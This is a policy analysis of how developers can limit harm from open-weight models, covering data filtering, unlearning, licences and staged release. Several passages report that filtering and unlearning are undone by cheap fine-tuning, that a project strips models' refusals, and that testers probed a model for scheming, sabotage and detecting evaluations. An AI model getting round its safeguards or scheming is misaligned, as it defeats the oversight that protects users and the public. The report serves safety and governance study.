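Three studies from 2026 found mixed evidence on how well filtering training data works. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was only about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are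 far larger.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the model with the extra step needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest models, the extra step only tripled the amount needed.

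Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. It is also far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures are hard to compare because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and O'Brien and colleagues how well it answers questions.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied protein language models, which make predictions about proteins and usually have open weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models noticeably worse at predictions about viruses, with little effect on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, with three billion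 weights. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

The missing protein data were public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of material that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The protection therefore seems to depend mostly on how hard the missing data are to get. Restricting access to the most dangerous data could make filtering more effective, but only for data that are not already public.

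Tse and colleagues still consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites its tenfold advantage over later safeguards. However, filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues report that it has not durably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and that one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective.

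They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking without harming defensive security work. This gap is serious because the best open-weight models now considerably increase the danger of cyberattacks. A general assistant can be useful without knowing most of virology, but few customers would want one that could not understand software flaws.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model. Developers achieve this by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ for every set S of possible models. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding a person's record makes any outcome at most about 11%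 more likely, so the model can hardly have memorised it. The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same information. If an address appears in fifty records, the factor e^0.1 becomes e^5, or about 148. A widely quoted novel loses protection in the same way. Differential privacy also does little about dangerous knowledge, because a model can still learn whatever many documents have in common. The noise makes models less capable as well. VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion weights that Google trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

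### Unlearning

A developer may discover a problem only after training the model. Because retraining costs so much, researchers have looked for ways to change the finished weights instead. They call this unlearning, which in the broad sense means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or abilities.

Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the unwanted data. Because training involves chance, retraining could produce many slightly different models, so an exact method must produce the same models with the same probabilities. Approximate unlearning only has to come close. One common definition of approximate unlearning uses the inequality from differential privacy, but compares the unlearned model with a retrained one and requires it to hold in both directions.

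Exact unlearning is possible for fairly large models if the developer prepares for it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the data, the random choices and other settings during a training run. To remove examples, he went back to a version of the model saved before it had seen them and repeated the rest of the run without them. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate reference run bit for bit.

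The method saves little work when the unwanted examples are scattered. If one page appears at a random point in training, the developer has to repeat half of the run on average. With 99 pages at random points, the first comes on average 1% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat 99%. Other exact methods divide the data among parts of a model so that only some parts need retraining. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can't apply these methods to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

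Most unlearning methods for language models come with no proof that they match retraining the model without the unwanted material. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to stop a model from showing it. The main removal method, gradient ascent, trains the model in reverse on the unwanted material so that the model is less likely to produce it, but this can badly damage the model's other abilities. *SoK* also discusses evidence that many supposed removal methods only suppress the knowledge.

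They suggest that data protection law may require personal data to be removed, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. That makes sense for a hosted model, but once weights are released, suppression may be least adequate for harmful knowledge. People who want that knowledge have a strong reason to undo the suppression, while few would go to the same trouble to recover a stranger's address.

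Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining, and use words like "suppression" for the rest. This would also help regulators, who might otherwise assume that a model which has "unlearned" someone's data no longer contains any trace of that data.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Researchers disagree about how to tell whether unlearning has worked. The most direct test is to compare the model with one retrained without the data. But retraining a large language model just for comparison is infeasible, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), so most researchers use substitutes.

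A common substitute is to ask the model about the subject and count wrong answers as success. Yoon and colleagues object that a model that refuses every question would score very well, while a properly retrained model might still answer some from general knowledge. They give the example of a model that learned to reason by training on mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. The model may stop reproducing those solutions but keep the skill it gained from them.

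Tougher tests check whether the forgotten material can be brought back, but these can mislead too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model then did better on questions about other fictitious authors, although it could not have learned about them earlier because it was released before they were invented. An improvement after further training therefore doesn't prove that a model had retained the information.

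Prompts used to test whether a model has forgotten something can themselves supply the answers. Feng and colleagues examined a well-known test with about 1,300 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in which specially chosen prompts raised a model's accuracy to nearly 55%. Specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and the prompts could hold about 1,500, so the answers may have come from either the prompts or the model's memory. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate how much a model has forgotten.

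This uncertainty doesn't make unlearning safe to rely on. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works on keeping models from learning or retaining data, and their own experiments found that forgetting was often shallow. They also proved limits on how much a model can recover after certain kinds of unlearning, but these limits hold only if changes to its weights stay below a given size, and someone who has downloaded the weights can make larger changes. AISI considers current defences against harmful fine-tuning easy to undo in minutes.

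The results are no better for copyright. Researchers tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books, but Feng and colleagues report that the model's memorisation was unchanged when it was later measured. A court or regulator might still accept unlearning as a reasonable effort, and Bogen and colleagues think the law should expect no more of it than that. But it would be risky to publish weights on the assumption that unlearning had removed a dangerous ability.

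### Corrected versions

After release, a developer can publish a corrected version, as CNIL and AISI suggest. This helps only if people switch to it, and no one seems to have measured how many do.

The reception of Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that users may refuse a correction that makes a model less useful to them. Stability AI released the model in November 2022, after filtering its training images to remove sexual content. Many users complained, partly because the new version was worse at drawing people. Stability AI loosened the filter and released version 2.1 within two weeks, but many people kept using the earlier version 1.5. The filter may not be the only reason, because version 2.0 also interpreted prompts differently and responded less well to artists' names.

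Some users have good reasons to keep an old version, since switching would mean repeating their tests or fine-tuning. Many others may never hear about the correction. The developer can reach some of them by replacing the files on the model's page, since software that fetches a model by name usually downloads the latest version. But Hugging Face normally keeps earlier files in the page's history, and users can set their software to fetch those.

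Developers could make users more likely to adopt a correction by including it in a model that is better in other ways. Businesses often move to stronger models, and those that do will get the correction even if they don't care about it. This could prevent much of the harm to privacy and copyright, especially if popular hosted services switch, but it would do less to prevent harm from dangerous abilities.

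### Filters, watermarks and fingerprints

Some developers supply filters with their weights. Anyone running the model can switch them off, but AISI considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse. A company building a chatbot for schools, for example, has good reason to leave them on. The filters can block dangerous instructions, as well as some private details and passages from books. But a filter that protects particular people may need a list of their names, which a developer could hardly publish.

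Watermarks and fingerprints can help to show where a model came from, but they don't restrict what it can do. A watermark is a pattern that the developer puts into the weights before release, while a fingerprint is a feature the model already has, such as the precise values of its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes these values only slightly, so a close match between two models suggests that one descends from the other. Genmod misses derivatives whose makers have not labelled them, but a hosting platform could use such comparisons to find them.

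This could help with all three kinds of harm. A developer could pass on an erasure request to the maker of an unlabelled derivative, an author could send the platform a more complete takedown notice, and the platform could find altered copies of a model it had banned. AISI compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle will be getting platforms to adopt them. Platforms would still have to check whether each derivative contained the harmful material, since a match shows only where the model came from.

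### Which measures reach a copy already downloaded?

A downloaded copy keeps the effects of whatever the developer did before release, including filtering, differential privacy, unlearning and watermarking, although its holder may be able to undo some of them. After release, the developer can correct that copy only if the holder installs the corrected version and leaves the filters on. A watermark or fingerprint can identify the copy only if someone else can examine it. If the holder does nothing, new protection can come only from measures outside the model, such as fixing the software flaws it could exploit.

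## Can a licence keep control of weights after release?

A licence sets the terms on which people may lawfully use, change and share the weights, but it can't take the file away from anyone who has it. It therefore mainly affects people who want to obey the law or have something to lose in court. Its legal force is also doubtful, because developers may own no copyright in their weights.

### How a licence works

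A copyright licence lets people copy a protected work on certain conditions, and anyone who copies it without meeting them infringes the copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of a free open-source licence can be conditions of this kind. Courts treat other terms as ordinary promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. The difference matters for weights because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who agreed to it.

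### Permissive licences

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, change and sell a model for any purpose. Under the MIT licence, anyone who passes on a copy must include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence requires anyone to install a corrected version.

Some developers add their own condition to a standard licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, keeps the MIT permission to use the software "without restriction". It also requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2".

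### Licences that restrict uses

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers write rules about acceptable uses into their licences, to make responsible use "legally enforceable". These licences are often called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The licence for the language model BLOOM forbids using the model to defame or harass others, and the licence for the first Stable Diffusion models forbids using them to give medical advice. Anyone who passes on such a model must pass on the restrictions too.

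In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), including some of the designers of these licences, examined almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face. They found use restrictions on 12.1% of the models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. Some developers have used both types. DeepSeek, for example, restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

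### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta combines use restrictions with commercial terms. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama model came out needs separate permission from Meta. The Llama 3.1 licence, reprinted in CrowdStrike's product documentation, requires anyone who distributes a model built with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The Llama 4 licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, also gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to models that process images as well as text. Restrictions like these can disqualify a developer from the AI Act's exemption for open-source models.

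Meta can terminate the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the files, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. This comes closer to a recall than anything in a permissive licence, but it works only if Meta learns of the breach and the user actually deletes the files.

A company can change the terms of a hosted service much more easily than the licence on weights it has released. In July 2026 Meta dropped the 700-million-user limit and the EU restriction from the terms of its hosted service, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). Meta could also have tightened those terms and cut off customers who refused them. But people who downloaded Llama 4 still have the files and the licence they accepted.

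### Does the developer own a copyright in the weights?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that a licence probably cannot keep control of released weights in the United States, because copyright is unlikely to protect them. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and although engineers select the data and the training method, an algorithm sets the billions of individual weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights mainly determine how a computer turns an input into an output.

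Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which a developer could cite as a file of numbers that people can't read but copyright still protects. They argue that a compiler translates code written by a person, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

A developer might own copyright in something other than the weights themselves. The software that runs a model may qualify, but users can run the weights with other software. The developer's selection of training data might be creative enough to protect, though taking nearly everything on the web hardly is. Finally, a developer could train a model to memorise text that the developer owns and then claim that the weights contain a copy, which is the same argument that authors make in court against AI companies.

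No court seems to have decided the question. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a novelist whose book a model has memorised may have a stronger copyright claim over the weights than the company that trained the model.

### Copies from a mirror

A developer without a copyright has to rely on contract. Meta and Stability AI make people accept terms before downloading models from their official pages. Someone who downloads the same model from a mirror may never see those terms, and Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. The developer might sue the person who made the mirror, but that would not create a contract with the people who downloaded from it.

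Even a person who clicked "accept" may have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides some contract claims under state law, and US courts disagree about which. In 1996 one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use that came with a telephone database on CD-ROM. In 2022 another rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that the website was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

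Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be most hostile to terms that forbid building competing models. A narrow ban on a harmful use, such as impersonating someone, has a better chance of being enforced because it concerns more than copying. The terms that matter most for safety may therefore be easier to enforce, but only against people who accepted them.

Laws against hacking are unlikely to help. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break the federal hacking law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to treat fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its safeguards as hacking, since the developer has already given the user the whole model.

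### Can a developer revoke a permissive licence?

Apache 2.0 describes its copyright licence as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, and some lawyers argue that an owner can withdraw a permission that nobody paid for. But a court would probably protect a business that had relied on the licence to build a product. The developer can publish its next model on stricter terms, but those terms won't apply to the earlier one.

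If weights have no copyright, revoking the licence achieves even less, because nobody needed permission to copy them.

California relies on revocation in its AI Transparency Act, which is meant to make AI-generated content traceable. A developer covered by the Act must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to label its output. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Revoking the licence does not stop the model from producing unlabelled images, and Henderson and Lemley call this a best-effort approach that gives people very little incentive to comply.

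### Who would sue?

In 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a breach of its responsible-use terms, and none seems to have done so since. Developers had good test cases, because licences for image generators almost universally forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people have made them anyway. The San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but under California's unfair competition law, which does not depend on a licence.

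Developers have reasons not to sue over breaches of their licences. Many train their models on text from other companies' websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms. If a developer won, website owners could cite the ruling against it, and if it lost, the weakness of its licence would be public. A developer also has more to gain from suing a competitor than from suing someone who uses its model to harass strangers.

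After its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting copies, but gave up as the model spread and recipients contested the notices. More recently, a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf led Heretic, a project that modifies models to stop them refusing requests, to remove its Llama derivatives from the pages it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

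### How often people follow licences

People who build on a model often drop its licence terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licences of 1.6 million models and traced popular ones into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to a project, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. When the model had an AI-specific licence, such as one that restricts how the model is used, the project had a licence of the same type in only 0.4% of links.

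The 0.4% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers looked at the licences that projects declared, and a programmer can publish their own code under the MIT licence while still following Meta's terms for the model it calls. But AI-specific licences commonly require the project to include the original terms, and someone who sees only the MIT label won't know about any restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues also found that 86.4% of the conflicts in applications could be solved by choosing a different licence, which suggests that more of them come from carelessness than from defiance.

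Laufer and colleagues found that licences also tend to become more permissive from one generation of fine-tuned models to the next, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. For example, descendants of models under a Llama 3 licence tend to be labelled Apache 2.0.

Uploaders neglect even the light duties in permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences and found that only 4.2% included the full licence text and only 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Uploaders who leave out a page of text are unlikely to comply with a more demanding duty to replace the model.

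Breaches can also be hard to detect. In March 2026 the software company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but only after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Some users asked why Cursor had not displayed the Kimi name. A model running inside a company's private network would not attract the attention that this prominent product did.

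### A duty to update

Some licences have required users to keep up with corrections. The licence for the first Stable Diffusion models required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Many people stayed with version 1.5 when the filtered version 2.0 came out, and the clause seems to have led few of them to switch. They could argue that 2.0 was a new model rather than an update, since Stability AI had trained it from scratch.

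Suppose a developer writes a stricter clause that requires users to install any corrected version within 30 days, delete the old one and impose the same duties on anyone they give the model to. The developer then discovers that its model has memorised thousands of home addresses, and publishes a version without them.

A large bank downloaded the model from the official page, where an employee accepted the licence and gave a work email address. When the notice arrives, the bank's lawyers want to avoid a dispute, even if the clause might not be enforceable. Engineers test the new version, repeat the bank's fine-tuning and delete the old files. The clause has worked, though these steps may take longer than 30 days. But if the lawyers had read the clause before the download, they might have chosen a model under Apache 2.0 instead, so the bank could keep the version it had tested.

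A hobbyist who got a compressed copy of the weights from a stranger's page that didn't include the licence has agreed to nothing and receives no notice of the new version. If he hears about it, he may switch out of decency or because it works better. The developer is unlikely to sue him, since it would struggle to find him and to show that it had lost any money.

A criminal who uses the old version to look up the addresses of people he intends to defraud already risks prison, so a breach of contract doesn't worry him. He may also learn from the developer's notice which version to keep. If the police identify him, they can charge him without relying on the licence.

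The clause might also stop a researcher from keeping the old version to study how it memorised the addresses. Henderson and Lemley raise a similar concern about Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, which forbids circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Such a term can deter careful universities from doing this research without affecting the people it was meant to stop.

### What licences add to privacy, copyright and safety law

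Licences are probably most useful for privacy. A developer that collects licensees' contact details and requires them to update can pass on an erasure request with a deadline, as CNIL's advice on contract terms envisages. Companies in the EU that process personal data have legal duties anyway, so the licence mainly makes them act sooner. Companies elsewhere may have no obligation to replace the model except under the licence.

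Licences do less for authors, because a developer can't give permission to copy a book whose copyright it doesn't own. If a model contains a copy of a novel, the MIT licence on the weights doesn't protect a downloader from a copyright claim by the novelist. If a court ordered the developer to recall the model, a termination clause that covered this situation could still help by letting the developer demand that licensees delete their files. Under Apache 2.0, the developer could only ask them to do so.

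For safety, a licence is most useful against companies that sell access to the largest models, because these companies are few and have assets to lose. A developer could require them to keep filters on, block abusive customers and stop offering a version when told to, but it would need to write these duties into the licence before release.

Supporters of use-based licences accept that enforcement is weak. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether people obey the terms as "severely lacking", and suggest fingerprints, watermarks and public channels for reporting violations. These might reveal that a suspicious website runs a particular model, but seldom what someone does with a copy at home.

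Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A statute binds people who never accepted a licence, and prosecutors can enforce it even if the developer does not want to sue. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* presented licences as a complement to legislation, and they are easier to defend as a complement than as a substitute. A developer can add a licence in a day, while Britain needed an Act of Parliament to make it an offence to possess models made to generate child abuse images.

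## What does releasing in stages achieve?

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights, because a licence can't bring them back. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, using what each step shows to decide whether to go further. This can reveal problems while the developer can still fix or withhold the model, but it only helps if someone tests for the right problems and the developer is willing to stop.

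### From internal use to public weights

In the first stage, internal use, only the developer's staff can run the model. They have the weights, so they can fine-tune the model to find out how dangerous an altered version could be. But they may share the blind spots of the people who built it, and few developers employ many virologists or specialists in child protection.

Vetted outside testers can supply that expertise. They also depend less on the model's success, but they may worry that reporting unflattering results will lose them their early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could relieve this worry by deciding who gets access.

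A developer that first offers a model through monitored hosted access can see what large numbers of people do with it, including things no tester thought to try. If the developer then offers hosted fine-tuning, it can also see what customers want to change, what data they train on, how many try to remove the safeguards, and how much training that takes.

A developer may next give the weights to approved recipients, who can study the model's internal workings and alter it in ways a host would not allow. If the developer then publishes the weights, it can learn how people use the model when nobody screens them, but it can apply what it learns only to its next model.

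Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. It seems safer to place it one stage earlier, when the weights first leave the developer's computers, because any recipient can then publish them.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out a similar scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Gradual release is an odd item on this list because it is a way of moving through the others. Solaiman treats screening users as a separate choice, because a developer can screen the users of a hosted service or the people who download a model. Screening works better for the hosted service, where the developer can cut off someone it approved by mistake.

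Solaiman and colleagues later turned from release to access, meaning what people need to use a model once it is available. They consider the cost of running it, the skill required and how useful the released material is. The chips needed to run DeepSeek-V3 cost at least $256,000 in early 2025, for example, but anyone could use the hosted model for about a dollar per million output tokens.

Access can therefore keep widening after the developer publishes the weights. A model that only a few laboratories can run on release day may reach far more people once someone compresses it, sells cheap access or builds an easy-to-use app. The developer has to consider these later steps before publishing, because it will have no say in them afterwards.

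### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights instead. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI released models of increasing size rather than widening access to a single model. The weights released at each step could not be recalled, but they belonged to a weaker model than the one OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI could then use people's experience with one size to judge the next. This approach fails if the larger model can do something the smaller one could not do at all, rather than just doing the same things somewhat better.

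*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes how the lab watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. Four research organisations studied the 774-million-weight model and the unreleased full version. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas examined whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

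Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. In announcing the final release, OpenAI wrote that the small increase over the 774-million version had made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had created that baseline by publishing the 774-million version less than three months earlier. The increase over the 355-million version, published in May, was more than four times as large.

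The research also showed that defences were not ready. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. Suppose that such a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and that one text in a hundred is machine-written. Of 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written most of the flagged texts. OpenAI published the full model anyway, partly to help researchers improve detection.

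By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had done it.

Critics had objected from the beginning. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI in February of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce its work. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them.

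Other groups could build similar models in the meantime. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights. Following OpenAI's example, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of their model Grover, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own. But that August two recent graduates of Brown University published a full-size replica of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

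OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which gave researchers time to study the model before the full version was public. This doesn't show that staging prevented harm, because GPT-2 might have done little harm if OpenAI had published it all at once. OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it did not say how serious the evidence would have to be. Others published larger models before the release was finished, but OpenAI completed it as planned to provide a full example of a staged release.

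### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. Meta later sent takedown notices, but they did not stop the files from spreading.

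Meta's approval process could keep the weights private only if no recipient leaked them. Suppose each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them, on purpose or through carelessness. With 20 recipients, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. With 1,000 recipients, it is more than 99%. A developer that gives weights to hundreds of people should therefore finish any tests that might stop a public release before it sends the first copy.

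Stable Diffusion leaked this way before LLaMA did. Stability AI planned to host the model before publishing its weights, but Solaiman notes that they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. Solaiman considers screening an unreliable way to control downloadable models, though it still makes sharing them harder. Screening makes little difference once a working link to the weights is public.

A developer can avoid much of this risk by letting approved researchers work on its own computers, where they can alter the weights without downloading them. This is less convenient for the researchers, and it gives the developer some power over what they study. But if a researcher turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer can close the account.

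### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, a start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. Two weeks later, it explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). At each step, it intends to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and to use what it learns from each release to decide on the next.

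Under the policy, the company considers whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It judges safety by what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. Readiness depends on outside defences, such as whether organisations can fix their software early and catch attacks in progress. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be safe enough next year, even if nobody changes it.

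Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. Thinking Machines proposes to manage this conflict with monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders. It adds that the stages must follow one another quickly, because what defenders learn from an old model soon becomes irrelevant.

For Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make a harmful ability easier to use. Either can add risk even if a model is no more capable than its rivals.

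The company ran three sets of tests itself. The first measured the models' knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second tested how the models responded to direct requests for harmful content, and whether they behaved harmfully when using software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The innocent prompts were included because a model that refuses everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

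Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect evaluations. The company also fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous an altered version could become.

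From these results, Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. That is believable, since its launch post, *Inkling*, says the model "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". This also made Inkling an easy case for the policy. A harder case would be a model that was better than every other open-weight model at building cyberattacks, because the comparison with existing models would no longer favour release.

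The policy also leaves the company to decide how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, and a popular open model could bring it customers. Outside testers make the evidence more trustworthy, but they did not make the decision.

Inkling had no public hosted stage, because the full weights came out on launch day. Inkling-Small had something close to one. The company previewed it on July 15 and planned to publish the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had published them by the end of the month.

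In November the company applied the policy more fully to a new model. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could at first use and fine-tune the hosted model, but they could not download the versions they trained until the weights were public. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Announcing the timing before the test results are in makes it awkward to hold back the weights, because customers start to plan around the release. Still, the testers had a chance to warn the company of problems while it could act on them.

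### What a hosted stage can miss

People who test a hosted model usually see only how it responds to prompts with its safeguards in place. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) points out that such tests set only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave and can't fully assess the risks of open weights. Letting testers fine-tune the hosted model helps a little, but the host decides what they may train. The developer therefore also has to attack its own model before release, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), or let outsiders do so on the developer's computers.

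Finding little misuse during the hosted stage is also weak evidence that people won't misuse the model once the weights are public. Someone planning a crime has little reason to use a service that records requests when the developer has promised to publish the weights in ten days. The hosted stage is better at revealing accidental harms, such as bad advice to a distressed user, because the people involved aren't trying to hide.

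These stages have become shorter. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In 2026, Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, Moonshot held back Kimi K3's for less than two weeks, and Thinking Machines planned to hold back Inkling 2 Small's for about a week. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years.

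Commercial pressure is probably part of the reason. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 overtook one another at cyberattacks within about three months, so a company that waited nine months might publish a model few customers wanted. Thinking Machines reasonably argues that slow stages can make defensive research obsolete, but the argument also suits a company in a hurry. Developers can save some time by giving testers unfinished versions during training, though the last phase of training can add dangerous abilities after those tests.

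Competitors can also publish first. Once a rival has released an equally capable model, waiting protects fewer people, and a developer may reasonably shorten its remaining stages. But if each company expects the others to go first, they may all cut their testing before any of them has released anything. The replicas of GPT-2 show that others do sometimes publish first, although AI21's restraint shows that competitors may also follow a cautious example.

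### Objections and memorisation tests

Staging could also help with privacy and copyright, because a hosted stage lets people find their own data in a model while the developer still controls every copy. OpenAI's published findings on GPT-2 focused on persuasion, extremism, detection, misuse and bias. In December 2020, thirteen months after the last stage of GPT-2's release, Nicholas Carlini of Google and colleagues showed that they could make the model reproduce memorised text, including people's names, telephone numbers and addresses. Their method needed only the model's outputs and the probabilities it assigned to words, so testers could have used it on a hosted version and found the problem within the nine months of staging, if they had looked for it.

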